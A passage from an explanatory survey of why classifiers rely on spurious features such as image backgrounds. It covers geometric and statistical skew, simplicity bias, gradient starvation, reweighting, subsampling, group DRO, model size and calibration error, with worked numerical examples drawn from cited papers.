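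The upper bound comes from the minority group, where the background works against the right answer. Shape therefore has to contribute 1 + w_sp, and the norm this takes can't be larger than that of the shape-only classifier. Between the two extremes the bounds are loose. The lower bound is positive only if the ratio of the norms is below ¼, and for norms of 2 and 10 it gives 0.11, while the direct calculation gives 0.59. Nagarajan and colleagues did not aim for tight bounds. They also observe that the norm grows but can't yet explain why, though they suspect that larger samples contain more unusual, difficult examples.

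Nagarajan and colleagues measured the effect on medical survey data, where the task was to separate lower from higher levels of obesity using features such as height, weight and habits. In the original data, using public transport was almost unrelated to the label. A maximum-margin classifier trained on that data gave the feature 0.8% of the total norm and made no test errors. They then selected 581 training examples in which public transport use matched the label and 10 in which it didn't. The new classifier gave the feature 12% of the norm and was right for 99.5% of test examples that followed the correlation, but only 57.2% of those that went against it. Part of this loss may come from having so few training examples that went against the correlation.

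Geometric skew can also cause failure when the colour of an image is unrelated to its label. In another experiment, a network learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs tinted blue, except for about 20 tinted green. The proportion of green photographs was the same for both animals, so a developer who checked whether colour predicted the label would have found nothing wrong. Yet when all the test photographs were green, accuracy fell by at least about 20%. Subtracting the green channel from the blue one gives a normal picture for the blue photographs and a negative for the green ones. A classifier can therefore use this difference for almost every training image and fit the 20 or so exceptions separately.

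### Statistical skew

Training always stops after a finite time, before gradient descent reaches the maximum-margin direction. The four-point dataset has no geometric skew, so it shows how gradient descent behaves before it reaches that direction.

Both weights start at zero, so every example has the same loss and the same influence on the first step. That step changes each weight in proportion to the average product of its feature and the label (+1 for a cow, −1 for a camel). This average is 1 for shape and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 for the background. With p = 0.95, the background weight therefore grows 90% as much as the shape weight.

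Nagarajan and colleagues solve the rest of the training exactly for very small steps and the exponential loss, e^(−margin), which behaves much like cross-entropy. If t is the training time, meaning the number of steps multiplied by their size, then

$$w_{inv}+w_{sp} = \ln(1+2pt), \qquad w_{inv}-w_{sp} = \ln\big(1+2(1-p)t\big)$$

The table shows the background weight divided by the shape weight, calculated from these formulas.

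| Training time t | p = 0.75 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

For p = 0.95, extending training from t = 1,000 to t = 1,000,000 only about halves the ratio. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that in any easy task without geometric skew, the ratio falls in proportion to 1/ln t, and that it falls more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

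For p = 0.95, the background weight never falls but rises towards 1.47, where each minority example has 19 times the influence of each majority example, exactly offsetting its being 19 times rarer. Its ratio to the shape weight falls only because the shape weight keeps growing. That growth slows because examples the classifier already gets right with a large margin have little influence on it.

This kind of statistical skew does limited harm because the ratio is always below 1, so the classifier gets all four kinds of example right. At t = 1,000 and p = 0.95, it would misclassify a cow on sand only if the shape measurement fell below 24% of its usual value, perhaps because a rock hid most of the cow, or if the background measurement were more than four times its usual value.

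Sreekumar and Boddeti found something similar with small neural networks on two-dimensional clusters of points. When the classes were easy to separate, ordinary training was robust to the spurious correlation until about 99% of the examples came from the correlated distribution. They contrast this with the failure of maximum-margin classifiers. The two results needn't conflict, because a few compact clusters in two dimensions may produce much less geometric skew than thousands of varied digits.

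To isolate statistical skew in networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each of 30,000 digit images, one with a background that matched the label and one with a background that didn't. These 60,000 images have neither skew. They then added copies of the matching images until those outnumbered the others 10 to 1, for a total of 330,000 images. Copies don't change which classifier has the largest margin, so any extra reliance on the background must come from how training proceeds.

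The fully connected network trained on the enlarged set was more vulnerable to changes in the strength of the background or to a reversal of its correlation with the label. A ResNet showed the same effect on CIFAR-10 images with a coloured line as the spurious feature. The enlarged set also meant more weight updates per pass through the data, but according to the theory the extra updates should have made the networks rely on the background less.

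However, the ResNet was not fully robust even when trained on the set with neither skew. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect other causes specific to neural networks. Their linear theory also takes the features as given, whereas a network has to learn them and may find some easier to learn than others.

### Simplicity and availability

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, define a feature's simplicity by the decision boundary it requires. A feature is simplest if one straight cut separates the classes as well as that feature allows, and more complex if the boundary needs more pieces. For example, if the classes alternate in five bands along a line, the boundary needs four cuts.

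In one of Shah and colleagues' datasets, each image has a handwritten digit above a small photograph. One class has a zero above a car and the other has a one above a truck, so either half is enough to identify the class. After training a network, they shuffled the digits between images so that the digits no longer matched the class. The network's score fell to 0.5, the same as guessing. When they shuffled the photographs instead, the score stayed at 1.0, which showed that the network had learned to use only the digit.

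The digit and photograph matched in every training image in this experiment, so the data contained no reason to prefer one over the other. The trained networks still relied on the digit, a tendency called simplicity bias. Neither combining the answers of several networks nor training on adversarial examples solved the problem.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how well it predicts the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. Shah and colleagues describe earlier work by Hermann and Lampinen in which training increased reliance on useful features that were already partly readable from an untrained network. This suggests that availability partly precedes training.

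Another experiment by Shah and colleagues sets predictivity against simplicity, which is one form of availability. Each input had 50 numbers. The first was a simple feature that could classify at most 95% of examples correctly, because its values for one in ten examples were noise. Each of the other 49 was a five-band feature that could classify every example correctly by itself. Networks can learn five-band features quickly, but they relied exclusively on the simple feature, which made them less accurate on new data from the training distribution. The noisy-core explanation can't account for this, because the neglected features were more predictive.

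These datasets are artificial, and it isn't obvious how to count the pieces of a boundary between real cows and camels. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier researchers relied on such semi-synthetic data because they lacked a general definition of a feature. Morwani and colleagues supply one and rigorously establish the bias, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

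### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation is one explanation for why a network doesn't go on to learn features beyond those favored by simplicity bias. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* for a process in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

In a two-class problem with cross-entropy loss, an example with margin m influences the next training step in proportion to 1/(1 + e^m). This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0, where the network is unsure, and 0.007 at a margin of 5. If the background alone gives most cows a margin of 5, their shapes have about 1/75 of the influence on the weights that they would have had at the start. The network can therefore stop improving on shape before learning it properly.

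In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) show this with two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When they moved the crescents just far enough apart for a straight line to fit between them, the network used only the horizontal position, and its boundary passed very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser all failed to restore the curved boundary.

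Pezeshki and colleagues also prove a version of this for very wide networks, whose outputs are approximately linear in their weights. If two features overlap slightly in the examples they affect, making the stronger feature stronger reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof covers only two classes and two features, but they argue that the same reasoning extends to more.

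The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs instead of large weights. This discourages an example's margin from growing, so the example keeps some influence on training and the network can go on learning from the example's other features. In the crescent experiment, this restored the curved boundary.

### Where the explanations disagree

In all of these accounts, a network can reach low training loss without fully using the core feature, here the object's shape. Geometric and statistical skew can cause this even when shape is as simple as the background, while simplicity bias can do so only when shape is more complex.

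The two kinds of skew should also respond differently to changes in training. Adding copies of minority images until the groups are equal would remove a statistical skew but leave a geometric one unchanged, because copies are no harder to fit than the originals. Reducing the geometric skew would take new, varied photographs of cows on sand. Longer training should slowly reduce a statistical skew but not a geometric one, and it didn't help with the crescents.

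*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a model's preference for simplicity can harm some groups even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because one group's examples are more complex for the model than another's.

The role of the margin is less clear. In the geometric account, seeking the largest margin causes the reliance on the background. Puli and colleagues (2023) go further, blaming the preference for large margins in general and proposing loss functions that encourage equal margins on all examples instead. But Shah and colleagues' networks ended up with small margins, even though a boundary using all the features would have had a larger one.

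Part of this disagreement comes from measuring the margin differently. Nagarajan and colleagues calculate it for a linear classifier on fixed features, while Shah and colleagues measure the distance from an input to the network's curved boundary. A network can have small weights relative to the margins it achieves and still put its boundary close to the inputs, as the crescents show. The datasets also differ in whether the features conflict. In the digit-and-photograph images they never do, so using both increases the margin. With a minority group they sometimes do, so using the background increases the margin on some examples and reduces it on others.

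### Retraining the last layer

If a network has never learned the core feature, only changing its internal features can help. If it has learned the feature but gives it too little weight, changing the final layer may be enough, because that layer computes the answer from the features that the earlier layers extract, much like a linear classifier.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested the second possibility in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They kept the earlier layers fixed, retrained the last layer on data in which the spurious correlation doesn't hold, and found this enough to make networks robust. Sreekumar and Boddeti cite this and related work for the hypothesis that final layers give core features too little weight.

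The four-point formulas show why this can work. Suppose the earlier layers supply shape and background as two separate features. After training with p = 0.95 until t = 1,000, the last layer has a weight of 6.1 for shape and 1.5 for the background. Retraining only the last layer from zero on data with p = 0.5 keeps the background weight at exactly zero, because the gradients from matching and mismatched examples cancel out.

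In the digit-and-photograph experiment, by contrast, the output didn't respond to the photograph. The original test measured only the output, so it doesn't show whether the earlier layers had discarded the photograph. If they had, no new last layer could recover it. But networks do use the photograph when the training set includes mismatched images. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-class version in which 10% of the training images were mismatched. A ResNet-18 reached accuracies of 26% to 48% on test images whose digits were independent of the right answer, where using only the digit would have given about 10%. Networks may therefore ignore the core feature completely only when the training set has few or no exceptions to the spurious correlation.

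Retraining also requires someone to know which correlation to break. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* found that the group labels in standard image benchmarks don't cover all the spurious correlations in the data, so a retrained last layer could still rely on the unlabeled ones. Methods without group labels don't fully avoid the problem, because developers still use a validation set to choose between models, and that set reflects assumptions about how the data will change.

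### The learning rate

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can also change how much a network relies on spurious features. Barsbey and colleagues trained networks at a range of learning rates, in most cases until they fitted the training data perfectly, and then tested them on data without the spurious correlation. Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy, in per cent, across the rates they tried. The mismatched share is the proportion of training images in which the spurious feature disagreed with the label.

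| Task | Spurious feature | Mismatched share | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a digit | Its colour | 2.5% | ResNet-18 | 68.3 | 91.5 |
| Recognise the left of two digits | The brighter right digit | 2.5% | ResNet-18 | 85.4 | 95.6 |
| Recognise an object | A digit in the same image | 10% | ResNet-18 | 26.2 | 47.5 |

Results on ordinary photographs were less dramatic. For a pretrained Swin Transformer, a more recent type of image network, worst-group accuracy on CelebA ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%. That improvement is small given that the test set has only 180 blond men.

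The formulas for the four-point dataset assume very small steps, so raising the learning rate in them is equivalent to training longer. Barsbey and colleagues propose a mechanism that depends on confident errors early in training. Networks usually learn the simple spurious feature first and misclassify the minority examples. At a high learning rate the outputs grow quickly, so the network becomes very confident in these errors and the loss on them becomes very large.

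Suppose there are two classes and the network relies only on the spurious feature, which indicates the wrong class in a minority of 2.5% of examples. If the network's output for the class it chooses is 2 higher than for the other class, the minority accounts for 30% of the total loss. If the difference is 8, the minority accounts for 99.8%. The next training steps then mostly correct the errors on the minority, as if the training set contained many more copies of those examples. At a low learning rate, the network can instead keep relying on the spurious feature and gradually memorise the exceptions.

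In support of this, Barsbey and colleagues found that the networks with the highest share of minority loss at some point in training also tended to have the best test accuracy. This is only a correlation, and they say their explanation is incomplete. But it fits their finding that, on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, a high learning rate during the first 1,000 steps gave almost the full benefit, even if they lowered it afterwards.

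They also tested a suggestion by Puli and colleagues that high learning rates might help by making the losses on majority and minority examples more equal. Contrary to this explanation, the losses on two datasets of digits were more equal at the *low* learning rate, with differences ranging from slight to large.

Training settings other than the learning rate can also help. In a separate set of runs on coloured digits, accuracy ranged from 72% to 92% across learning rates, from 68% to 90% across batch sizes, and from 68% to 91% across values of momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Combining a high learning rate with weight decay raised the best result to 94%. Differences this large can exceed the gain from a method designed to remove spurious correlations, so comparing such a method with ordinary training means little unless researchers also tune the learning rate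 for ordinary training.

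## What extra parameters do to reliance on spurious features

The number of parameters can also change how much a model relies on spurious features. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa and colleagues trained models of many sizes on CelebA and Waterbirds. When the training loss gave extra weight to minority groups, larger models made fewer errors on average but more on those groups. Other training methods can give different results.

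### Larger models with extra weight on small groups

The CelebA model was a ten-layer ResNet, trained at widths from 1 to 96. The Waterbirds model was a logistic regression trained on between 1 and 10,000 random features, which were computed from the output of a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18 for each photograph. Both models used a reweighted loss, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training set so that all groups contribute equally. An image of a waterbird on land then counts 62 times as much as one of a landbird on land.

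The table gives error rates in per cent on the worst group. "Large" means any model that fits every training example.

| Dataset | Model | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Width 1 | 12.4 | 25.6 |
| CelebA | Large | 0 | Over 60 |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7 | 26.6 |
| Waterbirds | Large | 0 | At least 42.4 |

The large models did worst on the smallest group in each dataset, blond men in one and waterbirds on land in the other, although they had fitted every training image from those groups. Sagawa and colleagues take this as a sign of memorisation.

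Large models lost the benefit of reweighting, but small models trained by ordinary ERM also did badly on the minority groups. Without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every model size, above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds. Average error was lowest for large models, at 4.6% on CelebA and 4.2% on Waterbirds.

### Counting memorised examples

To find out which properties of the data matter, Sagawa and colleagues created 3,000 artificial examples, each with 100 core measurements and 100 much less noisy spurious ones. The spurious attribute matched the label in 90% of examples. A small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while large models levelled off at about 55%. Large models did best when the team replaced the spurious measurements with uninformative noise, or when the majority and minority groups were equal in size. Extra parameters increased worst-group error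 only when the majority group was large enough and the spurious measurements were informative enough compared with the core ones.

The proposed explanation is that, among models that fit the training set perfectly, training favours those that memorise the fewest examples. Suppose the background matches the label in 95% of 1,000 images, and the model can read the background without error. A model that uses the background then has to memorise the 50 exceptions. Suppose the core feature is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean y, where y is the label, +1 or −1. This number has the wrong sign in 15.9% of cases, so a model that uses it has to memorise about 159 examples. If the background matches in only 80% of images, a model that uses it has to memorise 200 examples, so using the core feature takes less memorisation. The two features require equal memorisation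 when the background matches in 84.1% of images.

Sagawa and colleagues formalise this with a linear classifier that receives the core feature, the spurious feature and many random noise features. With enough noise features, each example's noise vector is nearly at right angles to every other example's. The classifier can therefore memorise an example by adding weight along its noise vector, with little effect on the output for other examples. But this increases the norm of the weights, and gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which keeps that norm as small as possible.

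The table shows this for the 1,000 images. Its norms and error rates were calculated for this illustration, assuming that each image's noise has length 1 and is exactly at right angles to the noise in every other image.

| | Background matches in 95% | Background matches in 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions, background only | 50 | 200 |
| Exceptions, core feature only | 159 | 159 |
| Squared norm, background only | 191 | 640 |
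| Squared norm, core feature only | 463 | 463 |
| Squared norm, both features | 138 | 341 |
| Error on new minority examples, both features | 79% | 39% |

Ranking the two single-feature classifiers by norm gives the same order as ranking them by number of exceptions. However, the maximum-margin classifier uses both features. Even with 80% agreement, its error on the minority is 39%, compared with 16% for the core feature alone. Counting exceptions therefore predicts which feature the classifier will favour, but reliance on the background changes gradually and doesn't disappear at 84.1% agreement.

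### The theorem and its conditions

Sagawa and colleagues prove that the harm can be severe. Their Theorem 1 assumes that

- the majority groups make up at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples, and there are at least 100 minority examples
- the core feature has a noise variance of at least 1
- the spurious feature has a noise variance of at most 1/(16 ln(100n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority examples
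- the noise features have a total variance of at most n_maj/600².

If there are enough noise features, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3, with high probability. A model without noise features can't memorise anything. Reweighted training gives this model a worst-group error below 1/4 when the majority share is 2,000/2,001, the core variance is 1, the spurious feature is noiseless and the number of examples grows without limit. Reweighting makes the spurious feature unrelated to the label, so the trained model doesn't rely on it and its error is close to 16%.

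These conditions are extreme, requiring at least 200,000 majority examples and a spurious feature whose noise has a standard deviation of about 0.06 or less. About 5% of the Waterbirds training images go against the correlation, a hundred times the share the theorem allows. The theorem proves that the mechanism can work, but the evidence that it matters at ordinary levels of imbalance comes from the experiments.

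Sagawa and colleagues also point out that their analysis assumes the core feature is noisier than the spurious one, which need not be true. For example, geometric skew can make a classifier use the background even when the core feature determines the label exactly.

### Why reweighting stops working

A small model has to make some training errors, and the weights affect which ones it makes. A model that can fit everything doesn't face this choice. When an example's margin m is large, its cross-entropy loss is close to e^(−m), and multiplying this by a weight c gives

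$$c\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln c)}$$

Multiplying an example's loss by a weight c has the same effect as requiring its margin to be larger by ln c. A waterbird on land has 62 times the weight of a landbird on land, so its margin must be larger by about 4.1. That matters when margins are around 5, but very little when they are in the hundreds. Once a classifier has fitted all its training examples, gradient descent keeps increasing the margins, so a linear classifier ends up with the same decision boundary as it would without weights.

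Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether this also happens in nonlinear networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 images, with one class weighted up to 256 times as much as the other. The weights strongly affected the networks early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear relationship to the proportion of test images that the networks classified as dogs.

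Differently weighted networks also tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of them gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random seed. (The first figure compares majority votes over nine seeds, which should agree more often than single networks do.)

An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared norm of the model's parameters to the loss, restored some of the effect of importance weighting because it stops the margins from growing indefinitely, but dropout did not. Byrd and Lipton find it unsatisfactory that the effect of the importance weights depends on an apparently unrelated setting. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a theoretical account of why the effect fades, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*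 (2025) repeated the experiments with consistent results. Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes, so the evidence for groups with a spurious feature comes from Sagawa and colleagues.

### Removing majority examples

An alternative to reweighting is subsampling, which discards examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest one. This changes the set of examples that the model has to fit, whereas reweighting does not. If we subsample the 1,000 images with 95% agreement, 50 majority and 50 minority images remain. The background now matches the label half the time, so using it no longer reduces how much the model has to memorise. The maximum-margin classifier should therefore give the background a weight close to zero, and the error on new minority images should fall from 79% to about 16%.

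Sagawa and colleagues subsampled CelebA, keeping only 3.4% of the training images. A large model trained on these had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small model with reweighting. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. With subsampling, larger models did better on average and on the worst group.

Subsampling results in a higher average error than a large model can achieve with all the data. On CelebA, the average error was 11.1% with subsampling and 4.6% with ordinary training on the full dataset. Like reweighting, subsampling also requires group labels for the training set.

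*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), a theoretical study of small two-layer networks, suggests that discarding majority examples may also help by slowing the network's initial learning of the spurious feature. In the study's experiments, though, networks kept the spurious feature even after they learned the core one.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

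In the paper that introduced Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues tried a method that concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) chooses the parameters θ that minimise the largest average loss of any group g:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g} \ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)$$

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g. A large network can bring the loss on every example close to zero, which nearly minimises both this objective and the ordinary average loss. The network that ERM finds then scores almost as well as any other under group DRO, even if it has memorised the minority examples.

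The table compares test accuracies in per cent. MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs, and the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is negation words such as "never", which often appear in contradictions. The strong penalty is an L2 penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than the usual one.

| Dataset | Regularisation | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
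|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
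| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard regularisation, group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues report no improvement in general, but their figures show a gain of 17 points on Waterbirds. Networks can evidently reach the same training accuracy in different ways. The zero-loss argument implies only that these networks score equally well on the objective at the end of training.

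Strong regularisation prevents a network from fitting every training example. Under ERM, the resulting errors fall on the smallest groups because they contribute least to the average loss. With the strong penalty, ERM's worst-group *training* accuracy on Waterbirds was 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Regularisation alone therefore reduced worst-group accuracy on both image datasets, and it helped only when the objective also protected small groups.

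A strong regularisation penalty also helps reweighting. In the experiments on model size, it lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models on both image datasets, CelebA and Waterbirds. With this penalty, larger models seemed to do better on Waterbirds, but a small model was still best on CelebA. The type of regularisation matters too, since increasing the L2 penalty did not help the language model on MultiNLI.

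### Extra parameters as added regularisation

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse ordinary training without group weights. They divide each input into a core part x and a spurious part s, such as a boat and the blue water behind it. The label y depends only on the core part. To measure how much a model f has learned from the spurious part, they replace x with the core part x̃ of an unrelated example:

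$$C = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\tilde{x},s),\,y\big)$$

If the model's output for a truck on blue water still tends to follow the label "boat", the background must be responsible, and C is positive. A model that ignores the background has C = 0.

They prove that if the true relationship is linear, then for linear regression with more examples than parameters and no regularisation, the expected value of C is zero, however strongly x and s are correlated. The fitted weights equal the true ones plus an error that comes only from noise in the labels, and this error averages to zero. With far more examples than parameters, C is also close to zero in almost any single training set.

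Regularisation changes this. Suppose that x and s are single numbers with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, that y equals x, and that data are unlimited. An L2 penalty of strength λ applies to squared weights, so dividing the weight between x and s gives a lower total loss than putting it all on x. The table gives the resulting weights, calculated from Bombari and Mondelli's formula.

| λ | Weight on x | Weight on s | C |
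|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

At λ = 10, C is low again because the penalty has shrunk the whole output, but the background has nearly as much weight as the object. A classifier's choice of class depends only on the relative weights, so it can rely heavily on the background even when C is low.

With noisy labels and limited data, some regularisation lowers the loss on new examples from the training distribution. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the λ that minimises this loss lies in a range where C is positive and still increasing, provided there are enough examples per parameter and the core measurements are uncorrelated with equal variance. A developer who tunes λ on ordinary held-out data will therefore choose a model that relies to some extent on the spurious feature, because s carries information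 about x that helps when the data are noisy.

They then consider a model with p random features, where p is much larger than the number of examples n. They prove that its predictions approach those of linear regression with the penalty

$$\tilde{\lambda} = \frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde{\mu}^2}{\mu_1^2} + \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\,p}\,\lambda$$

Here 2d is the number of inputs, and μ₁² and μ̃² measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the activation function that produces the random features. The first term is positive even if λ is zero, so a very wide model behaves as if it were regularised. With 800 inputs, 2,000 examples and a tanh activation, this implicit penalty was about 0.05 and C was clearly positive. With an almost linear activation, the penalty was about 0.005 and C was close to zero.

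The first term doesn't contain p, so making an already very wide model wider doesn't increase it. The theorem can therefore explain why very large models use a spurious feature that plain regression would ignore, but it can't explain why worst-group error would keep rising as models grow.

Bombari and Mondelli analyse ERM, so their results need not conflict with the benefits of strong regularisation for group DRO. On Waterbirds, strong regularisation lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%. Their theory is consistent with that drop, though it covers regression and not the network that Sagawa and colleagues trained.

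### Model size under ordinary training

Developers without group labels can't reweight or subsample by group, or use group DRO. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, therefore tested ERM with several families of image networks and with BERT, a language model. They varied depth and width and trained every model until it fitted nearly all its training examples. The tasks were Waterbirds, MultiNLI and two CelebA tasks, one of which was classifying blond hair.

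Increasing model size did not raise worst-group error in any of these settings. It made almost no difference for models trained from scratch. Larger pretrained models consistently did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI but not on CelebA. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152's worst-group error was about 18% lower than a ResNet-18's.

These results don't contradict those of Sagawa and colleagues, who also found no harm from size under ERM. Since only pretrained models improved, better features from pretraining may matter more than the number of parameters. Pham and colleagues used the same training settings for every size within a series, so tuning the learning rate for each size might change the trends. Larger models remained a poor substitute for group labels. Pham and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% for ERM on Waterbirds, compared with 84.6% for group DRO.

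*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that larger pretrained models often had higher worst-group accuracy when developers balanced the classes, which requires only class labels. The largest improvements were 12% for models that fitted every training example and 40% for those that didn't.

Theoretical results are less uniform. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, studied two groups with the same distribution of inputs but different rules for the label. In regression on random features, making an overparameterised model larger reduced the minority's error or left it unchanged. In plain linear regression with little noise, it increased the minority's error. In their classification simulations, larger models helped the minority when the two groups' rules were broadly similar and harmed it when the rules conflicted.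 The theory is only indirect evidence about spurious features, because nothing in its inputs distinguishes the groups, whereas in Waterbirds the background is visible.

The table brings together the experiments on images and text. It compares larger with smaller models trained in the same way.

| Training method | Worst-group error of larger models |
|---|---|
| ERM from scratch | About the same, usually high |
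| ERM after pretraining | Lower on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, about the same on CelebA |
| Pretraining, then balanced classes | Often lower |
| Reweighted groups, weak or no regularisation | Higher once the model fits every example |
| Reweighted groups, strong regularisation | Higher on CelebA, apparently lower on Waterbirds |
| Groups subsampled to equal size | Lower |

Developers without group labels therefore have little reason to choose a smaller model to protect minority groups. Those who have the labels and want to use reweighting should check whether the model can fit every training example. If it can, they should either regularise it strongly or subsample instead of reweighting.

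## Why wrong predictions come with high confidence

Training methods and model size affect how many minority examples a model gets wrong. But even a perfectly calibrated model will make confident errors if the correlations in its training data no longer hold, as with the background-only Waterbirds model, so not every confident error is a sign of poor training.

### A cow on sand

Suppose that cows and camels are equally common in the training data, and that 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A new photograph shows a half-hidden animal on sand, with a visible outline that is four times as likely for a cow as for a camel. If shape and background are unrelated among animals of the same kind, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds from the two pieces of evidence:

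$$\frac{P(\text{camel}\mid\text{shape, sand})}{P(\text{cow}\mid\text{shape, sand})} = \frac{1}{4}\times\frac{0.95}{0.05} = \frac{19}{4}$$

The probability of a camel is therefore 19/23, or 83%. This is correct for the training distribution, where 83 of every 100 such photographs show a camel. But where people use the model, the background may be unrelated to the animal. The sand is then no evidence either way, and the probability of a cow is 80%. The model still answers "camel" with 83% confidence, but it is right only 20% of the time.

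Across a whole dataset, suppose the shape always favours one animal by 4 to 1 and points to the correct animal in 80% of photographs. The table shows the results for a model that calculates every probability correctly for the training distribution.

| Shape and background | Confidence | Share of training images | Accuracy in training | Share of images in use | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
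| Point to the same animal | 98.7% | 77% | 98.7% | 50% | 80% |
| Point to different animals | 82.6% | 23% | 82.6% | 50% | 20% |

The background is the stronger evidence, so the model's answer always matches it. Accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, but average confidence falls only from 95% to 91%.

### Expected calibration error

Researchers usually summarise such gaps with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort n predictions into M bins by confidence, compare the accuracy in each bin with its average confidence, and weight the differences by the number of predictions in each bin, |B_m|:

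$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Computing ECE for the cow-or-camel model takes only two bins. The ECE is zero on the training distribution, but in use it is 0.5 × |0.80 − 0.987| + 0.5 × |0.20 − 0.826| = 0.41. A developer who checked calibration on held-out images from the original collection would not have detected this error.

A model can have an ECE of zero without being useful or calibrated for every group. A model that answered "cow" with 50% confidence for every photograph would also have an ECE of zero. The cow-or-camel model is wrong about every cow on sand in the training data, but this doesn't affect its ECE because the bins also contain far more camels on sand, which it gets right.

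### How training makes networks too confident

The cow-or-camel model is only as confident as its training data justify, but real networks are often more confident than that. One reason is that their weights keep growing after they have fitted every training example. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) explains that this happens because no finite weights minimise cross-entropy at that point.

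Suppose a two-class linear classifier has a margin of 2 on a training example and −1 on a new example, which it therefore gets wrong. Doubling the weights doubles both margins. The loss on the training example falls from 0.127 to 0.018, so training favours the change. The model's answers stay the same, but its confidence in the wrong answer rises from 73% to 88%. Doubling the weights again raises it to 98%.

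In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) observed a similar pattern while training a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Late in training, the network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its cross-entropy on those images rose, meaning that it was assigning worse probabilities.

In experiments by Guo and colleagues, expected calibration error (ECE) rose substantially as networks became deeper or wider. Increasing weight decay, which keeps the weights small, continued to improve calibration well beyond the setting that gave the best accuracy. A developer who tunes weight decay only for accuracy may therefore set it too low for good calibration. Guo and colleagues say they can't claim that these factors cause the miscalibration, although the behaviour of cross-entropy offers a plausible mechanism.

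### Confidence far from the training data

A network's confidence can also increase as inputs move away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged.

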